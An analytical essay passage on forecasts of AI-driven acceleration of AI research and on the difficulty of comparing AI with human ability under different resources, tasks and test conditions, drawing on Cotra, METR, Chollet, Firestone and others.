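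1. A model improves through better software and through more computing power for training. Suppose that the two used to contribute equally, at one unit of progress a year each. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still adds one, software must add three. It therefore has to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the true contributions are uncertain.
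2. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally and only the researchers speed up, progress rises with the square root of their speed. The researchers must then work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing speed-up to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that they now need about tenfold.

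She compares this to every researcher doing everything, including reading and talking, ten times as fast, so that they live through ten days for each day outside. Ten times as many staff would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of gain "serial labor acceleration". A company has reached fourfold acceleration if it would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have its staff work four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved even fourfold acceleration when the company reported that figure.

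Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about twelvefold, according to Cotra. That fits her calculation, but such reports are weak evidence. People often use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so they may feel far more productive than they are.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI causes. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the final models, which is separate from the computing power used for experiments. By his formula, software would improve 2.5 times as fast if labour and experimental computing both rose 2.5-fold. Labour alone would have to rise 5.3-fold to have the same effect. He estimates that accounting for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The researchers'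 speed-up would then be well below Cotra's tenfold figure.

METR's result came earlier than predicted in *AI 2027*, one of the boldest forecasts. In that scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026 and triples it in January 2027. Cotra's range for Anthropic in October 2026 is already a factor of two to three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the result several months ahead of the scenario. He says a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could intervene.

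Whether the acceleration continues depends on which description of the slow steps is right. Suppose researchers work ten times as fast but progress has only doubled. Under Amdahl's law, this means about 56% of the original work was sped up, and even infinitely fast researchers could raise progress to only 2.25 times its original pace. Under a formula like Tadepalli's, the pace would keep rising as researchers became faster.

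*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This counts against a limit as close as 2.25, but the details of METR's bottleneck analysis are redacted. METR also reports that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

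### Human and organisational change

Better benchmark scores don't change medicine or government until people put the models to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the speed of progress in AI's abilities does. Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In their view, even a very powerful technology spreads only as fast as people reorganise their work around it.

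METR's estimate doesn't contradict Kapoor and colleagues, because it concerns how quickly one company improves its models on tasks with clear answers. They take the automation of AI research seriously and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle to its use. They attribute that belief to many AI executives and link to Amodei's essay as an example. Amodei only partly holds this belief, since he expects slow experiments and clinical trials to limit the speedup in biology to roughly tenfold.

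Kapoor and colleagues also use medicine as an example. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, summarises their argument that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would ask how to redesign the trials instead of treating the delay as proof that AI can't help.

Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of twelve, only 1.5 times as fast. Regulators could shorten the eight years by removing the gaps between testing stages, but they couldn't make a five-year survival study finish in one year. They could also allow ten times as many trials at once if there were enough patients, doctors and money. New drugs would then appear ten times as often, as Amodei's forecast requires, but the first additional ones would still take eight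 years to arrive.

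## Whether a human remains a meaningful standard of comparison

Forecasters often describe future AI in human units, such as 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times normal speed. These descriptions depend on knowing what it means for a machine to match or outdo a person. If one student has an hour for an exam and another has a year and a library, a better mark for the second doesn't show that he is smarter. A machine with far more speed, memory and computing power than a person has a similar advantage. "Smarter than a human" can mean that the machine gets better results with everything it has, or that it would get better results with the same resources as a person. A machine can be smarter in the first sense without being smarter in the second.

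### One machine, five comparisons

A hypothetical machine repairs ten software faults an hour, while a trained person repairs one equally well. The machine rents for $750 an hour, and the person earns $50. The machine performs 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 5 kilowatts, and the person's brain is assumed to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts. The machine learned from a million repaired faults and the person from 2,000. If the machine had learned from only 2,000, it would repair one fault every ten hours.

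| What each side gets | Faults the person repairs | Faults the machine repairs | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 10 | machine, 10× |
| $750 | 15 | 10 | person, 1.5× |
| One kilowatt-hour | 50 | 2 | person, 25× |
| 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations | 1 | 2 | machine, 2× |
| One hour, after 2,000 training examples | 1 | 0.1 | person, 10× |

Some of these rankings depend on facts unrelated to ability. If the rent fell to $375 an hour, the machine would also be ahead on cost, although it would work exactly as before. The ranking by operations depends on how much computing the brain does. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range, the person would be 50 times ahead, and at 10¹⁷, the top, the machine would be 200 times ahead.

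Which resource to hold fixed when comparing an AI with a human depends on what is scarce. A hospital treating a dying patient has little time, and most companies care about money. A spacecraft has limited energy. A doctor studying a rare disease may have only a few dozen cases to learn from, so the amount of training data matters most.

### Would a superhuman AI resemble a fast person?

A superhuman AI's resources may differ so much from a person's that comparing the two is misleading. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI could have advantages in speed, stamina and copying even before the quality of its thinking improved. A very fast person would still have one body and one lifetime of memories. If a thousand copies of an AI work on a problem and pool what they learn, it isn't clear whether to compare them with one person or a thousand.

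Yudkowsky and Soares usually avoid the term "human-level intelligence" because it has several reasonable meanings. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another online supplement to their book, they guess that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a child, although it could recite from far more textbooks. They suspect that the model made up for shallower thinking with a vast number of memorised patterns. If so, a child and a model can reach the same correct answer in different ways, and that answer doesn't imply that they share other abilities.

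They still use people to define their terms. They call an AI superhuman if it would do better than the most competent individuals in a fair comparison across many kinds of difficult task. They call it superintelligent if neither individuals nor groups could compete with it in any domain of practical importance. Human ability is a threshold in these definitions, and we can infer little from it about an AI far beyond that threshold.

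A machine 10,000 times as fast as a person would do in a week what would take the person 192 years. Speed, memory and copies may in principle only give the same kind of mind better equipment, since a person with enough time and paper could follow the same steps, but this has little practical meaning when the steps would take more than a lifetime.

Comparing an AI to a fast person is more useful as a lower bound on what the AI could achieve. An AI that could do everything a person can, only faster, would achieve at least as much as a fast person. But present-day AI can't do everything a person can, so it may achieve less than its speed suggests.

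### Counting only results

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines perform tasks "that would require intelligence if done by humans". This definition puts no limit on the resources a machine may use. A participant in the discussion of Erdil's post similarly said that what matters is how fast a system can solve problems, not how many FLOP/s it has.

Yudkowsky and Soares also favour this view when they discuss AI's practical effects. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they imagine a brother who composes better music than his sister, while she writes better novels. It is hard to say which is smarter, but if she were better at two thousand things and he at one, it would be silly to call them equals. They argue that nobody needs an exact ranking of ChatGPT, people and fruit flies to see that AI is improving at more and more skills and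 will eventually surpass people at very important ones.

Judging AI by its results rather than the resources it uses seems right if the question is how AI will affect the world, because an inefficient machine can still put people out of work or design a weapon. Resources then matter only because they affect price and availability. But results on familiar tasks are a poor guide to results on unfamiliar ones, especially for machines.

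### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that skill at a task is evidence of general ability in a person but not necessarily in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn many other things. A chess program may owe its skill to its programmers or to millions of practice games. Chollet says that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. The skill then reflects the developers' intelligence and the amount of data they had, but not how well the program would handle something new.

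He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task adds the following to a system's score, and the final score is the average over all tasks:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, as a fraction of the information in the shortest solution to the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured the same way. Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner needs to see the same information repeatedly. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution the system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits its training examples.

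Suppose a person and a machine reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, with value and skill set to 1 and priors of 0.2 for each. Chollet's formula then divides 0.5 by the sum of priors and experience. If the person needs experience of 0.3 and the machine needs 2.3, the person scores 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, and the machine scores 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.2. Doubling the machine's speed would not change its score, because the formula counts information and not time, energy or computation. Chollet says those kinds of efficiency could be added, but he considers efficient use of information the most useful target for AI research.

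In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet argues that a fair comparison between humans and AI requires both to be capable of learning the same range of tasks, to reach the same level of skill, and to start with similar knowledge. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and the correct output, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea that objects persist when something covers them. Neither the test-taker nor its developers should have seen the puzzles before.

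Such a test may not capture intelligence in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

Copying also complicates the comparison. The imaginary machine needed a million examples, 500 times as many as the person. But if its owner runs 1,000 copies, that is 1,000 examples per copy, half as many as each person needs. Under Chollet's formula, the machine would still count as a poor learner, which is useful to know if the work changes. If the work stays the same, the number of examples needed for learning matters much less to a machine's owner than to a school.

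### What "thinks faster" measures

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil also objects to saying that AI thinks faster than people because it writes faster. Systems that do one simple thing can do it very quickly, and they tend to slow down as they become more general. Judged by output speed, a calculator would think faster than GPT-4, and he considers this an unhelpful way to use a single scale from slow to fast.

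Another participant replied that speed is well defined once someone names the tasks. We can compare two systems' times on any task both can do, but a system that can't do a task is neither faster nor slower at it. A calculator is much faster than GPT-4 at arithmetic, but this has no consequences for other work. He suggested comparing systems on the hardest tasks that both can do.

Erdil answered that people want a general measure so they can conclude that AI will "accelerate the pace of history", but that speed at particular tasks doesn't establish this. The other participant agreed that such speed wouldn't establish it until an AI could do research by itself, and said that its speed at research would then be what mattered.

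The reply works as a definition, but it supports Erdil's warning against carrying a ratio from one task to another. Which tasks "both can do" also depends on how much time each side gets. For example, a 1997 chess program running on an ordinary computer could match a champion only if it had hours per move. A claim about speed therefore needs to specify a standard of quality as well as a task.

### Inability and unfair conditions

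A system can also fail a test because of the test's conditions. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows from what it manages to show. Babies drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they do expect unsupported things to fall.

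Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues added a model of the human retina to several classifiers. To fool these, they had to give the cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.
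- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some classifiers label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd. But the classifier has to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people labels from the same list, their choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each side.** People recognise an object from a small piece of a picture until the piece shrinks below a certain size, and then their accuracy collapses. Classifiers seemed to get worse gradually, but researchers had selected the pieces to suit people. With pieces selected for machines, the classifiers' accuracy collapsed too.

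Sometimes a difference between people and machines remains under fair conditions. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine did little better than chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. Firestone concludes that these networks really lacked the ability. The networks date from 2018, so the result isn't evidence about current models.

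Firestone counts differences in hardware speed and capacity among the conditions that can hide an ability. By this standard, many of AI's advantages over people are superficial. Someone who knows the method can multiply two 50-digit numbers on paper, but needs much longer than a computer. A psychologist studying how people think should allow for this difference in speed, as DeepMind did for the opposite reason when it limited AlphaStar's speed. The difference should still count for a bank that needs the answer today.

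### Which human?

Researchers disagree about which people to use as the standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, prefer the whole world population. They rate a question by the share of people who could answer it. If each level is ten times as rare as the one below, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they use a language model to estimate the world's results from those of smaller groups, such as schoolchildren, and the accuracy of the scale is limited by the accuracy of those estimates.

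A poorly chosen human standard can make a machine look better or worse than it is. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a study in which raters compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions with answers that doctors had posted on Reddit. They rated 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the doctors'. Collins thinks the low human score is often more noteworthy than the AI's high one. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns of the opposite mistake, "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability. For example, critics who mock a chatbot's careless error may forget how often people make the same one.

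Giving the person tools changes the standard even more. Computers multiply vastly faster than an unaided person, but someone with a calculator spends nearly all their time typing in the numbers. Since almost everyone who does office work has a computer and the internet, an unaided person is a strange standard for such work. If the person can also use AI, the question becomes how much the person adds to what the AI can do. The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that matching a human is now the minimum for most digital tasks. He proposes calling people "AI-competitive" on tasks where they do at least as well as the best available AI.

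For a large group of AI agents, the fairest standard may be a team or a whole profession. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, so comparing them with one mathematician would reveal little about each agent's ability. The largest possible standard is all of humanity. Erdil multiplies 8 billion people by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each to get 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and says that if AI computing exceeded this by orders of magnitude, there would be a good case that AI's thinking had become faster in an important sense. Sharma estimates that AI computing in 2024 totalled at most 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s, about a seven-hundredth of Erdil's figure.

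### Why "human level" is hard to locate

Even if people agree on a human standard, AI doesn't reach it all at once. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and AI reaches the standard in one more of them each year. "Human level" could then refer to the first year, the fifth or the tenth. By the tenth year, the first skill will have had nine years to improve beyond the standard. Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes this point in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015). An AI at least as good as people at everything would be far better than them at many things, so most people would regard it as extremely superhuman. Romero and colleagues find this imbalance in current models, whose knowledge is further ahead of people's than their other abilities are.

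The range of human ability may also be very wide. Yudkowsky has argued that AI should progress quickly from the level of an ordinary person to that of Einstein, because the gap between them is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. But Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) observes that in many fields computers took decades to get from mediocre human performance to the best. Grace suggests that people can have nearly identical brains and still differ greatly in performance. More recent progress has sometimes been much faster, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI went from a silver-medal standard to perfect scores in two years.

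A comparison with humans can be meaningful even when the boundary of human-level ability is vague. Yudkowsky and Soares note that there was no exact day on which computers began to play chess at a human level. But computers had clearly passed that level by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

### Advice for an employer, a test designer and a forecaster

An employer should judge mostly by results, taking into account the work of checking them. On GDPval, checking removed nearly all of GPT-5's speed advantage. Chollet accepts skill at a task as the right measure when people want the system to do only that task, exactly as specified. His own measure, how efficiently a system learns new skills, matters when the work changes. For example, if the employer of the imaginary machine switched to a new programming language with only 2,000 known faults to learn from, the person would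 be the better choice.

A machine's strengths and weaknesses don't go together the way a person's do. In *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, a journalism student spent two and a half hours on a news story and then watched an AI write three better-organised versions in seconds. But students judged AI differently when the work depended on knowing a community and its language. An editor could expect a person who writes such well-organised stories to know when to phone a source, but shouldn't assume that the AI does.

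The right test conditions depend on what the test is meant to predict. To predict performance at an existing job, the test should give the human and the AI the tools they would each use at work. To predict how well a system copes with new problems, it is better to follow Chollet's advice to limit the training data and use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

The designer of a test comparing AI with humans should record the conditions for the human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for their number, their qualifications and the time they had. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people get tired and an algorithm doesn't, so a long test may measure stamina instead of skill. Shorter sessions would help if the designer wants to measure skill, but not if the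 real job also involves long shifts.

Forecasters should name the ability that matters instead of predicting "human-level AI". *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* argues that human level is only a proxy for the abilities that matter, and that the proxy gets worse as AI gets closer to them. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* adds that an AI could be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian. Forecasters also need to consider more than how efficiently a system learns, because a slow learner can still spread quickly after training.

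The forecast should also include a price. Grace distinguishes AI that matches people at any cost from AI that does so for what a human worker costs, and expects the second to matter more economically. If AI first matched a skilled worker at 1,000 times the worker's wage, and its cost then halved every year, it would take about ten years to become as cheap as the worker. A prediction of "human-level AI" could refer to either end of that decade.
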